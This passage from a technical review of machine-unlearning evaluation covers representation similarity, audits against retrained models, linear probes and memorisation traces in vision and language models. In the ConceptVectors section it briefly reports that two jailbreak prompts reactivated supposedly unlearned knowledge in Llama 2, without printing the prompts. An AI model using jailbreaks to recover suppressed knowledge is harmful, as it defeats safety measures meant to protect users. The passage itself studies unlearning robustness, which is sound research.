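| SCRUB | 1.1 | 67.3 | 0.80 | 61.8 |
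| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.4 | 0.12 | 9.4 |

DUCK and pseudo-labelling had nearly perfect output scores, but all nine methods left the model more similar to the original than to the retrained model. Gradient ascent, random relabelling and SalUn produced models with very low similarity to both and retain accuracy below 20%, so they had wrecked the network.

The original model, with all 100 classes intact, scored 84.6 (first row of the table). DUCK and pseudo-labelling improved on that by only about two points, and the other methods produced models further from the retrained model than the original was. Kim and colleagues also rank the methods by a score that combines CKA with a measure of how well the features transfer to new tasks, but they leave the original model out of this ranking. From their figures, it would score about 0.81, level with fine-tuning, above contrastive unlearning (0.78)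 and below DUCK, which ranks first with 0.85.

Results with two newer architectures, ConvNeXt and Swin, also show that high similarity to a retrained model is weak evidence of forgetting. Of the methods tested on each architecture, plain fine-tuning produced the model with the highest CKA with the retrained model. Yet the fine-tuned models still recognised 79% of the forget images on ConvNeXt and 63% on Swin.

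Being closer to the original than to the retrained model is also weaker evidence of failed unlearning than it seems. An unlearned model starts from the original's weights, so it inherits the random effects of that training run, whereas the retrained model comes from a separate run. Even if a method removed the 100 classes perfectly, the differences between runs could outweigh the effect of the removal. Training a second retrained model and comparing it with the first would test this. Kim and colleagues give the retrained model a score of 100, but this is its similarity to itself, so it doesn't measure how much separate runs differ.

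### Training only the last layer

Kim and colleagues suspected that unlearning methods mainly change the classifier's last layer, because this is the easiest way to satisfy a loss based on predictions. To test this, they ran each method once on the whole network and once on the last layer only. For many methods, the two resulting models had very similar representations and similar output scores.

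The experiment shows that changing the last layer alone was enough to get nearly the same output score as the fully trained version. Comparing the features of the two versions adds no new information. If training changes only the last layer, the features before it stay identical to the original's, so this repeats the comparison between the fully trained version and the original model. The experiment is a version of the head distillation that Jeon and colleagues used, on a much larger dataset and with methods that nobody designed as a sham.

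Full training may still have changed the encoder. CKA is insensitive to changes in weak directions, and images of birds and household objects may be a poor test of what happened to 100 randomly chosen classes. Kim and colleagues recognised the related problem that removing random classes barely changes the target, which is the retrained model. That model learns much the same features from similar classes still in the training data, so its CKA with the original on ImageNet was about 0.88.

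They therefore repeated the experiment with the 100 ImageNet classes most similar to those in a chosen collection. They measured the quality of the features with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each image by a vote among the five most similar images.

| Model | Office-Home accuracy | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.3 | 43.4 |
| Retrained without 100 random classes | 77.3 | 36.9 |
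| Retrained without the 100 most similar classes | 66.1 | 23.9 |
| Pseudo-labelling, 100 most similar classes | 76.2 | 37.3 |
| Contrastive unlearning, 100 most similar classes | 53.3 | 13.7 |

Retraining without the similar classes lowered performance by 14 percentage points on Office-Home and nearly 20 on CUB. Pseudo-labelling lowered it by only 4 and 6, although its classification accuracy was within about 2 points of the retrained model's on average. This is better evidence of leftover features than the CKA scores, because retraining makes a much larger difference here and the result doesn't depend on how CKA weights directions. Contrastive unlearning lowered performance more than retraining did. Its accuracy on retained ImageNet classes also fell well below the retrained model's, so it had probably damaged features needed for the other classes.

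### An audit against ten retrained models

Yong and colleagues made the missing comparison between retrained models. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 without the airplane class, each with a different random seed, and measured how much they differed from one another. Then they tested whether seven unlearning methods produced models within that range.

They used six diagnostics, all computed at the layer before the output. Two are CKA on the forget set and on the retain set. Two more are the cosines between the mean shift caused by unlearning and the mean shift caused by retraining, again for each set. The last two each use part of every forget image's representation. "Parallel" CKA uses only the component along the direction of the retraining shift, and "orthogonal" CKA uses the rest.

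To set the limits, they drew ten models at random, with replacement, from the ten retrained models. The scores between pairs of models in the draw gave a reference range. They then checked whether each unlearned model's score fell outside that range, and repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times. The verdict was "Detected" if a model's score was outside the range in at least 95% of the draws, "No signature" if it was outside in at most 5%, and "Inconclusive" otherwise. As a control, they ran the same test on another retrained model kept out of the reference group.

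The table shows four of the diagnostics. POUR-P and POUR-D are two versions of a method that acts directly on representations, and Amnesiac is the random-relabelling method described earlier.

| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Forget CKA | Retain CKA | Forget shift cosine | Retain shift cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range for retrained models | – | 0.777 to 0.836 | 0.914 to 0.936 | 0.934 to 0.960 | 0.439 to 0.654 |
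| Held-out retrained model | 0.0 | 0.800 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.543 |
| Original | 98.7 | 0.580 | 0.916 | – | – |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 0.517 | 0.819 | 0.925 | −0.280 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6 | 0.443 | 0.750 | 0.884 | −0.281 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.703 | 0.144 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 0.087 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 0.278 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 0.603 | 0.897 | 0.884 | −0.336 |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 0.627 | 0.915 | 0.816 | 0.401 |
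| POUR-D | 0.0 | 0.630 | 0.891 | 0.849 | 0.064 |

The audit detected every unlearning method on all six diagnostics, except that the results for POUR-P were inconclusive on the two retain-set diagnostics. The held-out retrained model showed no signature on five diagnostics. Its result was inconclusive on the forget-set cosine, where it fell outside the range in 18% of draws.

Forget-set CKA is 0.58 for the original model and about 0.80 for a retrained one, which gives a scale for judging the unlearning methods. SSD closes roughly a tenth of that gap and POUR-D a little under a quarter. SCRUB and Boundary Shrink end up further from the retrained models than the original was. Amnesiac and UNSIR also failed, in different ways. Amnesiac almost completely rearranged the airplane representations but kept those of the retained classes fairly similar, while UNSIR scores near zero on both sets because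 it damaged the whole network, cutting retain accuracy to 28%.

Although the retrained models never trained on airplanes, they agree with one another about airplanes more closely than the original model agrees with them. One plausible reason is that a retrained model has to represent airplanes in terms of the classes it was trained on, so it represents some more like birds and others more like ships. The original model learned to treat all airplanes alike, which would remove much of that pattern. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

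### Why passing the audit proves little

Yong and colleagues deliberately make the test one-sided. A score outside the range shows that an unlearned model differs from retrained ones by that measure, but a score inside it only means that the measure found no difference.

In the table, for example, the original model's retain-set CKA is 0.916, within the range for retrained models, even though the original model still recognises almost every airplane. The other diagnostics also miss some changes. Forget-set CKA, for instance, cannot detect a shift shared by all the airplanes, although the shift cosine may.

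A "Detected" verdict doesn't show that the concept survives either. UNSIR gets this verdict because it broke the network, and a method could also get it by scattering the forget class in a way that retraining wouldn't. Yong and colleagues also ran a relearning test to find out whether a mismatch has practical consequences. Models unlearned with SSD and POUR-D recovered the class sooner than retrained models did.

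The retain-set cosine needs particular caution because it may reflect little more than the shifts' shared starting point, the original model. Suppose retraining has no consistent effect on the retained classes, and the original and retrained models simply place the retain centroid at slightly different random positions. In many dimensions, the shifts from the original to two retrained models would still have a cosine of about 0.5, because both subtract the original's centroid. The observed range, 0.44 to 0.65, includes this value.

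If so, a method that removed airplanes and left everything else almost unchanged would fail this diagnostic, because nothing would push the retain centroid in that direction. Failing it is therefore weak evidence of a fault. However, SCRUB and Boundary Shrink moved the retain centroid about 4.6 times as far as retraining did, and SSD moved it 2.6 times as far. All three also had retain-set CKA below the range, so they did disturb the representation of the retained data.

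Comparing shifts across models also requires their dimensions to correspond. This assumption is more reasonable here than usual because the CIFAR-10 models started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. Networks trained from independent random weights would not have the same correspondence.

Yong and colleagues conclude that the remaining mismatch is concentrated along the direction of the retraining shift. They checked this against 100 random directions and the 45 directions between pairs of retrained models, but the results support the conclusion only for some methods, not for unlearning in general. It is well supported for POUR-P and POUR-D, where similarity along the retraining direction was lower than in both controls and similarity elsewhere was higher. The support is weaker for SSD, whose similarity along the retraining direction was near the middle of the scores for random directions.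 For SCRUB, the comparison with random directions gave no evidence that the retraining direction is special, and UNSIR and Amnesiac mismatched almost everywhere.

The results also depend on the layer and the measure. At the three earlier layers that Yong and colleagues examined, even the original model had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one. They also tried SVCCA, which aligns the main directions of variation and then compares them. The unlearned models looked closer to retrained ones under SVCCA than under CKA, partly because the held-out retrained model itself scored lower.

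They found similar gaps with CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, a larger ResNet and a small vision transformer, but used only one retrained model as the reference in each case. The full audit covers one network and one dataset. It also has only one control model, which is too few to estimate how often the test would wrongly flag a retrained model. Testing each of the ten reference models against the other nine would give a better estimate without training more models.

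### Does an unlearned model need to resemble a retrained one?

Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, disagree with the standard behind this audit. They compared original, unlearned and retrained vision transformers layer by layer. The models started from ImageNet weights and were then trained on CIFAR-100, and the forget set was 3,000 individual images. All three models were very similar in the early layers. They differed mainly in the later blocks and the final normalisation layer, and the change was sharper in ViT-Small than in Swin-Tiny.

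Unlearning did not necessarily make a model's internal representations more similar to the retrained model's, but the unlearned models still did well on output measures. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. On Swin-Tiny, it scored 0.975 for matching the retrained model's accuracy, compared with 0.670 for the original model. On a version of the measure that replaces forget accuracy with the result of a membership inference attack, it scored 0.902, compared with 0.586 for the original. Zhao and colleagues conclude that successful unlearning doesn't require a model to reproduce a retrained model's internal representations.

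Yong and colleagues count this same pattern as a failure. Because the benchmark defines success by outputs, it shows that outputs can match when representations don't, which Yong and colleagues also accept, but it doesn't show whether the mismatch matters. The experiment is also an imperfect guide to concept unlearning, because the forget images came from classes that stayed in the training data. The retrained Swin-Tiny still classified about 70% of them correctly. Nobody was trying to remove a concept, so there was less reason for the representations to change.

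A more basic objection is that matching a retrained model may be impossible, as Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. To see one way this can happen, suppose a very simple "model" consists only of the average of its training data, and someone asks it to forget one example with the value 4.

| Training data | Original model | Retrained without one 4 |
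|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 4, 4 | 2 | 1.33 |

The two cases have the same original model and the same request but different correct answers, so a method that uses only the trained model and the forget example can't get both right. Access to the retain set would solve this particular problem, but many methods don't use it, and the developers of a large model may no longer have all of its training data.

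Yong and colleagues reply that they use retraining as a reference for research benchmarks and don't claim it is the only valid notion of forgetting. They also use ten retrained models, so an unlearned model doesn't have to match any particular one. Their defence is reasonable for class unlearning, where the labels define exactly what to leave out. They acknowledge that concepts in general are harder, because a concept may not correspond to a unique set of training examples. Someone who wants a model "retrained without bioweapons knowledge" has to decide whether to exclude virology textbooks, and each choice gives a different reference.

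### When retraining is not possible

Retraining time varies widely. Training the ten reference models for the CIFAR-10 audit took just under one hour on an A100 graphics processor. Kim and colleagues needed about 78 hours to retrain a single ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an RTX 4090, so ten would have taken more than a month on the same machine. Retraining even one large language model is usually infeasible.

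If a model learned the forget data during fine-tuning, researchers can retrain it by repeating only that stage. Yong and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the released base model again without the forget examples. This suits benchmarks such as TOFU, because the base model should contain no information about TOFU's fictitious authors. But it doesn't work for hazardous biology that a model learned in pretraining, because the base model already contains that knowledge.

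For pretraining knowledge, the closest substitute is a model trained on filtered data, from which developers have removed documents about the concept. A filter that relies on labels would miss the unlabelled biology that Wybitul and colleagues suspected in their adjacent articles, so a model trained on the remaining text could still know part of the concept, which would make it a worse reference.

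Developers may also have the resources to train only a small model on the filtered text. CKA can compare models with different numbers of dimensions, because both tables of dot products have one row per input. But a small model differs from a large one in many ways unrelated to the filter. A second small model, trained on the unfiltered text, would show how much of the difference the filter caused.

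A concept the model has never seen, such as the trucks in Hatami and colleagues' experiment, can serve as a reference without retraining. CKA needs the same inputs in both models, so it can compare the original and unlearned models separately on the forget, retain and never-seen sets, but it can't compare trucks with unlearned frogs directly. If unlearning changes the representations of newly invented authors as much as those of the forgotten authors, it has probably changed how the model handles questions about people in general.

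Kim and colleagues suggest using similarity to the original model as a stand-in, with lower similarity taken as a sign of more unlearning. This takes little compute, but their own results show that it can be badly misleading. Gradient ascent left very little similarity to the original model and reduced accuracy on the retained classes to 11%, while pseudo-labelling kept the model similar to the original and its accuracy on those classes at 79.5%. Gradient ascent would rank as the better method on this measure alone.

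## Whether the concept can still be read from the activations

The similarity scores in the previous section compare whole sets of representations, so they can miss a concept that occupies only one or two directions. A linear probe looks for the concept directly. A researcher freezes the model, computes the representations of labelled examples and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from them. For a forget set and a retain set, the probe is

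$$p(\text{forget} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

where $h$ is a representation, $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and training chooses only $w$ and $b$. If the probe does well on new examples, anyone with access to the activations and some labelled data could recover the label from a weighted sum of them. The clustering attack that Le and colleagues studied is harder for an attacker because it uses no labels.

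### Readable without being visible

Suppose each representation has two coordinates. The retain group is centred at $(0, 0)$ and the forget group at $(0.5, 0)$. Within each group, the standard deviation is 0.1 in the first coordinate and 10 in the second.

The centroids are very close together relative to the spread of the data. Two points are about 11.3 apart on average whether they come from the same group or from different ones, so the silhouette score is only about 0.003. But a threshold of 0.5/2 = 0.25 on the first coordinate is 2.5 standard deviations from each centroid. If the groups are normally distributed, this threshold misclassifies only $\Phi(-2.5) \approx 0.6\%$ of points.

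The noisy second coordinate dominates the distances used to compute the silhouette score, but a probe can give that coordinate zero weight. A forget cluster can therefore disappear after unlearning even though a probe can still read the concept perfectly from the activations.

A linear probe can also miss information that a more flexible probe might find. For example, no straight line separates the two concentric rings from earlier.

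### Image classes after unlearning

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested seven unlearning methods by probing the classifiers they produced. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Each probe was a new last layer trained on all the classes, including the forgotten ones. The table shows percentage accuracy on test images of the forgotten classes, first for the model's own output and then for the probe. SVD here is a method that suppresses the forget class's directions without further training. UNSIR damages the network with noise designed to cause errors on the forget class, then repairs it with retain data.

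| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 → 94.0 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 75.9 → 75.9 | 66.0 → 66.1 |
| Retrained | 0.0 → 77.4 | 0.0 → 85.2 | 0.0 → 60.9 | 0.0 → 30.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.7 → 89.7 | 53.2 → 73.8 | 65.0 → 74.5 | 50.9 → 63.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 → 67.1 | 0.0 → 67.2 | 0.3 → 62.3 | 0.0 → 54.7 |
| SVD | 0.0 → 61.8 | 0.0 → 67.0 | 55.6 → 74.1 | 59.0 → 63.6 |
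| Random relabelling | 0.0 → 92.5 | 0.0 → 79.0 | 0.0 → 72.1 | 1.0 → 57.8 |
| SalUn | 0.0 → 92.6 | 0.0 → 77.8 | 0.1 → 72.7 | 3.4 → 56.5 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 → 74.8 | 0.2 → 72.4 | 0.3 → 66.9 | 5.5 → 56.9 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 → 85.3 | 3.8 → 73.6 | 14.6 → 67.6 | 9.7 → 61.1 |

After random relabelling or SalUn on CIFAR-10, the model never classifies images of the forgotten class correctly, but a probe on its activations does so almost as often as with the original model. When Gao and colleagues tracked random relabelling on the airplane class, output accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while probe accuracy hardly changed throughout.

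In the second row, a probe on the retrained CIFAR-10 model recognises 77% of the forgotten images, although that model never trained on the class. The probe must therefore be using features that the network learned for other classes. Probe accuracy on an unlearned model is evidence of leftover knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds accuracy on the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, the excess is about 15 percentage points for random relabelling and SalUn and 8 for UNSIR, while SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD show none. For one class of CIFAR-100, no method shows any excess.

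It is odd that the probe scores 85% on the retrained CIFAR-100 model, ten points more than on the original. This may be because the score counts only images of the forgotten class, so a probe that assigns that label too readily scores high. On the retained classes, accuracy was 76.0% for the retrained model's own output and 74.1% for the probe, which means the probe got about 190 fewer of the 9,900 test images right. If most of that difference came from the probe labelling retained images as the forgotten class, it used that label wrongly more often than correctly, since the class has only 100 test images. Reporting the probe's false positives for the forgotten class would show whether this happened.

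The evidence that knowledge remains after unlearning is stronger when many classes are removed. On Tiny-ImageNet, probe accuracy is 30% for the retrained model but at least 55% for every unlearned one. Fine-tuning and SVD are uninformative here because the resulting models still correctly classify most of what the probe does, but for the other methods, probe accuracy exceeds the model's own accuracy by at least 24 points. On CIFAR-100, each group of ten forgotten classes makes up two broad categories, so the retrained model has fewer similar classes to learn useful features from. Kim and colleagues found the same thing when they removed related ImageNet classes instead of random ones.

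### Controls for what the probe learns

A probe trained on less data is less able to learn a class from scratch. Jeon and colleagues put new, randomly initialised heads on frozen CIFAR-10 encoders and trained them on only 2% of the data, about 100 images per class. The retrained model's new head recognised at most 41% of the forgotten class, while the heads for random relabelling and SalUn recognised over 82%. The gap was more than 40 points, compared with 15 in the experiment that used all the data. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but a wider gap makes sense because a probe should need few examples to learn a class that the network already represents well. Plotting probe accuracy against the number of training examples would therefore be more informative than reporting a single score.

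*ESC* (2025) also proposes a measure of what remains in the feature space, called the Knowledge Retention score. The paper's unlearning method removes activations in the subspace most important to the forgotten knowledge.

Training a probe on shuffled labels checks for a different problem, a flaw in the test itself. If the probe does well on new examples, there is such a flaw, such as near-duplicates shared between the training and test data. But this control can't rule out learning from general features. A probe trained with the true labels reaches 77% accuracy on the retrained CIFAR-10 model, and shuffling the labels would still bring accuracy down to chance.

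Another possible control is a class the model has never seen, as in Hatami and colleagues' comparison. If a probe on an unlearned model recognises 80% of frogs, the forgotten class, and a second probe trained on the same number of examples recognises 78% of trucks, which the model never saw, general features could explain nearly all of the frog result. If the second probe recognises only 40% of trucks, leftover knowledge of frogs becomes more plausible.

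### Features and classifier out of alignment

Gao and colleagues use neural collapse to explain the gap between outputs and probes. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears late in training, when a classifier makes almost no errors on its training data. The representations of each class move closer to their mean, and the class means spread out at equal angles around the overall mean. Each row of the head points in the direction of its class's mean, so the classifier in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean. With three classes, the means might be at $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, 120 degrees apart.

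Their Proposition 1 assumes that the original model has collapsed in this way and that unlearning doesn't move the class means. If training then raises the error on the forget class and lowers it on the retained classes, the best head reverses the forget class's row and adds a little of the forget mean to the other rows. For example, if the first class is the forget class, the new rows could be $(-0.5, 0)$, $(-0.3, 0.69)$ and $(-0.3, -0.69)$. An image at the first mean, $(1, 0)$, then scores −0.5 for its own class and −0.3 for each of the others, so the model misclassifies it. An image at the second mean scores 0.25, 0.75 and −0.45, so the model still classifies it correctly. The representations haven't moved, and a probe could separate the classes perfectly.

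The proposition shows that changing the head is enough, but it assumes fixed features, so it can't show that real methods leave the features unchanged. Gao and colleagues also measured the distance between each row's direction and its class's mean direction on CIFAR-10. This distance grew for the forgotten class and stayed small for the retained ones, but it would also grow if the features moved and the row didn't. The features probably do move under random relabelling, since Yong and colleagues found in their audit that the representations of forgotten airplanes were almost completely rearranged. The two findings are compatible because a method can rearrange the representations of images within a class and still leave the class easy to distinguish from others.

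Gao and colleagues then applied all seven methods to the last layer alone. With one CIFAR-10 class to forget, every method reduced forget accuracy to zero or almost zero while keeping retain accuracy above 93%. Plain fine-tuning forgot more this way than when it was applied to the whole network, which left forget accuracy at 47.7%. But with three classes to forget, the model still recognised 68% of the forgotten images after the SVD method was applied. As with Kim and colleagues' version of this experiment, the results don't show how training the whole network affects the features.

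They propose a class-mean classifier. At each epoch (a pass through the training data), they set each row of the head to its class's mean representation, minus the overall mean and scaled to length 1. They then freeze the head while the unlearning method trains the encoder. The method can no longer succeed by turning a row away from its class, so it has to change the features.

This makes unlearning much harder. On CIFAR-10, after random relabelling with the class-mean classifier, the model's output still recognises 81% of the forgotten class, and a probe recognises 86%. UNSIR does far better, with 13% for the output, 31% for the probe and 92% retain accuracy. Gao and colleagues write that these variants consistently score below the retrained model on the probe, but their results contradict this in 11 of 30 comparisons. Only UNSIR scores lower in all six settings. It is also debatable whether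 a score far below the retrained model's is desirable. Such a score is useful to someone who wants the class to be as hard to recover as possible, but a model that had never learned the class would not score that low.

### Information at every layer

Most probes examine one layer. The Information Difference Index (IDI), from Jeon and colleagues, adds up the evidence across the encoder. Let $Y$ be 1 for forget images and 0 for retain images, and let $I(Z_\ell; Y)$ be the mutual information between $Y$ and the representations at layer $\ell$, which measures how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the label. With superscripts for the unlearned, retrained and original models,

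$$\mathrm{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \left[I(Z_\ell^{u}; Y) - I(Z_\ell^{r}; Y)\right]}{\sum_\ell \left[I(Z_\ell^{o}; Y) - I(Z_\ell^{r}; Y)\right]}$$

Suppose the values at two layers are 0.6 and 0.5 in the original model, 0.5 and 0.3 in the retrained one, and 0.55 and 0.4 in the unlearned one. The IDI is $(0.05 + 0.1)/(0.1 + 0.2) = 0.5$, so unlearning closed half the gap between the original and retrained models. A score of 1 means the unlearned model has as much information as the original, 0 means it has as much as the retrained model, and a negative score means it has less than the retrained model.

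Jeon and colleagues estimate the information at a layer by freezing the network up to that point, resetting the remaining layers to random weights and training them to distinguish forget images from retain images. This is a probe with a deep network in place of a linear classifier, so it measures what such a network can learn to extract rather than all the information the layer contains. As long as different images have different representations, a layer contains everything needed to identify each image and hence its label, even in a retrained model.

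The table shows the average IDI over five runs. COLA, the paper's own method, tightens the clusters of the retained classes until the images to be forgotten fall into them.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 class (ResNet-18) | ImageNet, 5 classes (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.334 | 0.328 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.517 |
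| COLA | 0.010 | 0.040 |

The CIFAR-10 scores agree well with the linear probes, which also showed a large excess for random relabelling and SalUn and none for SCRUB. This agreement is useful because the two results come from different estimators and research groups. But the ranking changes on ImageNet, where SCRUB leaves more information than SalUn, so a result for one dataset and network does not reliably predict the result for another.

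A score of zero does not show that the unlearned model is indistinguishable from the retrained one, although Jeon and colleagues interpret it that way. An excess of information at one layer can cancel a deficit at another, and two models can contain the same amount of information about a label but represent it differently. SCRUB's score on CIFAR-10 is close to zero, but in their audit, Yong and colleagues found that its representations of airplanes were less similar to those of retrained models than the original model's were.

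### Memorised text in language models

A probe can easily distinguish one memorised text from one other text by their words. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) therefore tests whether a probe generalises to texts it hasn't seen. Rupa and Andy collected passages that a model had memorised, such as the MIT software licence, and wrote a paraphrase of each in a similar style. At each layer, they trained a probe to separate memorised passages from paraphrases using all pairs but one, tested it on the remaining pair, and repeated this for every pair. Each text appeared with 24 different neutral openings to add some variation.

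The design distinguishes a trace of memorisation from a general shift in the model. If unlearning moves the activations of all texts in the same way, that shift does not help the probe separate the two classes.

The probe might still be picking up some other difference between originals and paraphrases. As a control, Rupa and Andy ran the same procedure on two sets of paraphrases, neither memorised, and subtracted the control's accuracy from the main probe's. In the last layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the main probe was 99.2% accurate and the control 45.5%, a gap of 53.7 percentage points. They also trained probes on shuffled labels, which scored close to 50%.

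| Model | Memorised passages | Average gap over layers | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 0.347 | 0.537 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | 0.191 | 0.449 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 0.297 | 0.471 |

An untrained network with random weights gives an average gap of 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained Pythia-70M on the same seven passages, so more than half of the average gap does not come from memorisation. The random network's gap is largest in the first layer and vanishes by the last. The trained model's gap peaks at 0.643 in the fourth of six layers, so only the deeper layers provide evidence of memorisation.

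The probe could also be partly reading a difference in meaning, because the real licence begins by granting permission and both paraphrases begin by refusing it. The control compares two refusals, so it would not reveal this. A second experiment avoided hand-written paraphrases. It compared 30 documents from Pythia's training data that the model could reproduce almost word for word against documents from the same sources that it reproduced poorly. The largest gap was 0.413. This is better evidence, although 28 of the 30 documents came from GitHub, and the probe may be detecting predictable text in general.

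Rupa and Andy then applied four published unlearning methods to Pythia-70M. Probe accuracy in the last layer was 0.929 before unlearning. It stayed at 0.929 after gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and training the model to say "I don't know", and fell to 0.857 after RMU. These figures appear to be 13 and 12 correct answers out of 14, so they differ by one text. When the labels were shuffled, the best of five layers still reached at least 0.929 in 5% of trials. A single layer should reach that accuracy by chance less often, but the probe results are still weak evidence that the methods left the memory intact.

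Rupa and Andy ran a cleaner test on a tiny transformer that had memorised nine strings. They trained it to copy the outputs of a "teacher" with the same architecture that had never memorised the strings. The probability of the least-remembered string fell from 0.98 to 0.00003, and the model still predicted other text as well as before. But a probe reached 92% accuracy on the model, compared with at most 66% on the teacher. General features can't explain the difference, because the teacher serves as the retrained model.

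A probe whose accuracy is far below chance can still reveal the concept. Rupa and Andy propose training the model to remove the difference between memorised and control texts along the probe's direction. After this training, a new probe on the last layer of Pythia-70M got every held-out text wrong. They argue that this is not erasure, because an attacker could reverse the probe's answers and get them all right. They therefore report either the accuracy or 1 minus the accuracy, whichever is higher.

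That is a sensible warning against reading 0% as success, but leaving out one pair at a time can produce 0% on its own. Suppose the differences between three memorised texts and their controls along some direction are 1, 1 and −2, which sum to zero. If we leave out the −2, the probe learns a positive direction from the other two pairs and gets the third wrong. If we leave out a 1, the remaining differences sum to −1, so the probe learns a negative direction and is wrong again. Reversing its answers works for these three pairs because their differences sum to zero, but may not work for a new text. Testing the reversed probe on memorised passages that the method never trained on would show whether an attacker could use it.

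### Readable information and used information

A probe shows that information is available, but the model may not use it. In the toy head edit, the airplane class stayed perfectly readable although the edited head did not use it. To test this in Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the fourth layer. The gap at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the passages, and the probability of each token fell by at most 11% on average. The model therefore mostly does not rely on the probe's direction to produce the text. Later layers also rebuilt part of the signal.

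Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for concepts in a model's weights and kept only those that affected its answers. In each layer of a transformer, a component called the MLP adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the representation:

$$o = \sum_j m_j v_j$$

The vectors $v_j$ are weights, and the coefficients $m_j$ depend on the input. Multiplying a vector $v_j$ by the matrix that turns representations into token scores shows which tokens the vector promotes. One vector in Llama 2 promotes "Harry", "Hog", "Row" and "wand", so it seems to represent Harry Potter.

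Hong and colleagues used GPT-4 to score how clearly the top 200 tokens of each candidate vector expressed a concept, then checked the highest-scoring vectors by hand. They added random noise to each remaining vector and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed substantially but its answers about other concepts did not. The resulting benchmark, ConceptVectors, contains 105 vectors from Llama 2 and 180 from OLMo, both with 7 billion parameters.

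They then unlearned each concept and compared its vector before and after. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens that two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. Answer overlap (BLEU) measures how closely the model's answers about the concept match its original ones, with 1 for identical text. These are the results for Llama 2:

| Method | Cosine with original vector | Jaccard similarity of top tokens | Answer overlap |
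|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.119 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.186 |
| MEMIT, maximum entropy | 0.964 | 0.813 | 0.036 |
| Direct damage to the vector | 0.179 | 0.022 | 0.462 |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.985 means about 198 of the 200 top tokens stayed the same. All six fine-tuning methods scored at least 0.98 on Llama 2 and between 0.96 and 0.97 on OLMo, although they changed the models' answers a great deal. MEMIT, which edits the weights of selected MLP layers, changed the vectors more.

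This is good evidence that fine-tuning leaves these traces in place, but it is less clear how much of the concept they contain. Directly damaging a vector changed the answers less than the other methods did, so other weights must also carry the concept. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only MLP layers and concepts with a clear vector of their own. Fine-tuning also tends to make small changes to many weights, so a cosine near 1 might be normal for any vector after any fine-tuning. Measuring the vectors of unrelated concepts in the same unlearned models would show whether the method left the target concept's vector unusually intact or changed every vector very little.

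An intact vector also matters only if the model activates it. For ten concepts in Llama 2, the vector's average coefficient on questions about the concept was 2.50 in the original model. It fell to 2.14 after a variant of gradient ascent that also protects other text, and to 1.42 after direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer text about something else. Two jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions) raised the last figure to 2.03 and 2.16. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses the knowledge and that jailbreaks undo the suppression. But the same prompts also raised the coefficient in the original model, to 3.34 and 3.58, so they seem to activate the concept more strongly even without unlearning. The unlearned model can still use the vector, but it does so less than the original model, with or without these prompts.

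## How two-dimensional plots are made and used

A ResNet-18 represents each image as 512 numbers, but a scatterplot can show only two. Unlearning papers mostly reduce the dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE or UMAP. Each method preserves different properties of the data, so the same representations can look quite different in the three plots.

### PCA

PCA shows the data from the angle at which they are most spread out. It subtracts the mean from every representation and finds the direction along which the centred data vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first. A point's position in the plot is its dot product with each of these two directions. If $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along successive directions, the plot keeps this share of the total variance:

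$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Each of the toy classifier's four inputs has two coordinates, which we can reduce to one. The inputs have mean $(1.5, 0.75)$ and vary most along the direction $(0.84, 0.55)$. Measured from the mean along that direction, the airplanes are at 1.4 and 2.2, the bird is at 0.8 and the car is at −4.4. This single coordinate keeps 81% of the variance.

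The car is still far from everything else. But the first airplane is now closer to the bird (0.6) than to the other airplane (0.8), although the original distances were 2.8 and 1. Much of the difference between birds and airplanes was in the 19% of the variance that PCA discarded. A paper should therefore report the share of variance kept. Even a high share can mean little in a language model where one or two dimensions dominate, because the plot may show only those.

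### t-SNE

t-SNE is designed to keep each point's neighbours close and largely ignores longer distances. It converts the distances from point $i$ into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i}\exp(-\lVert h_i - h_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

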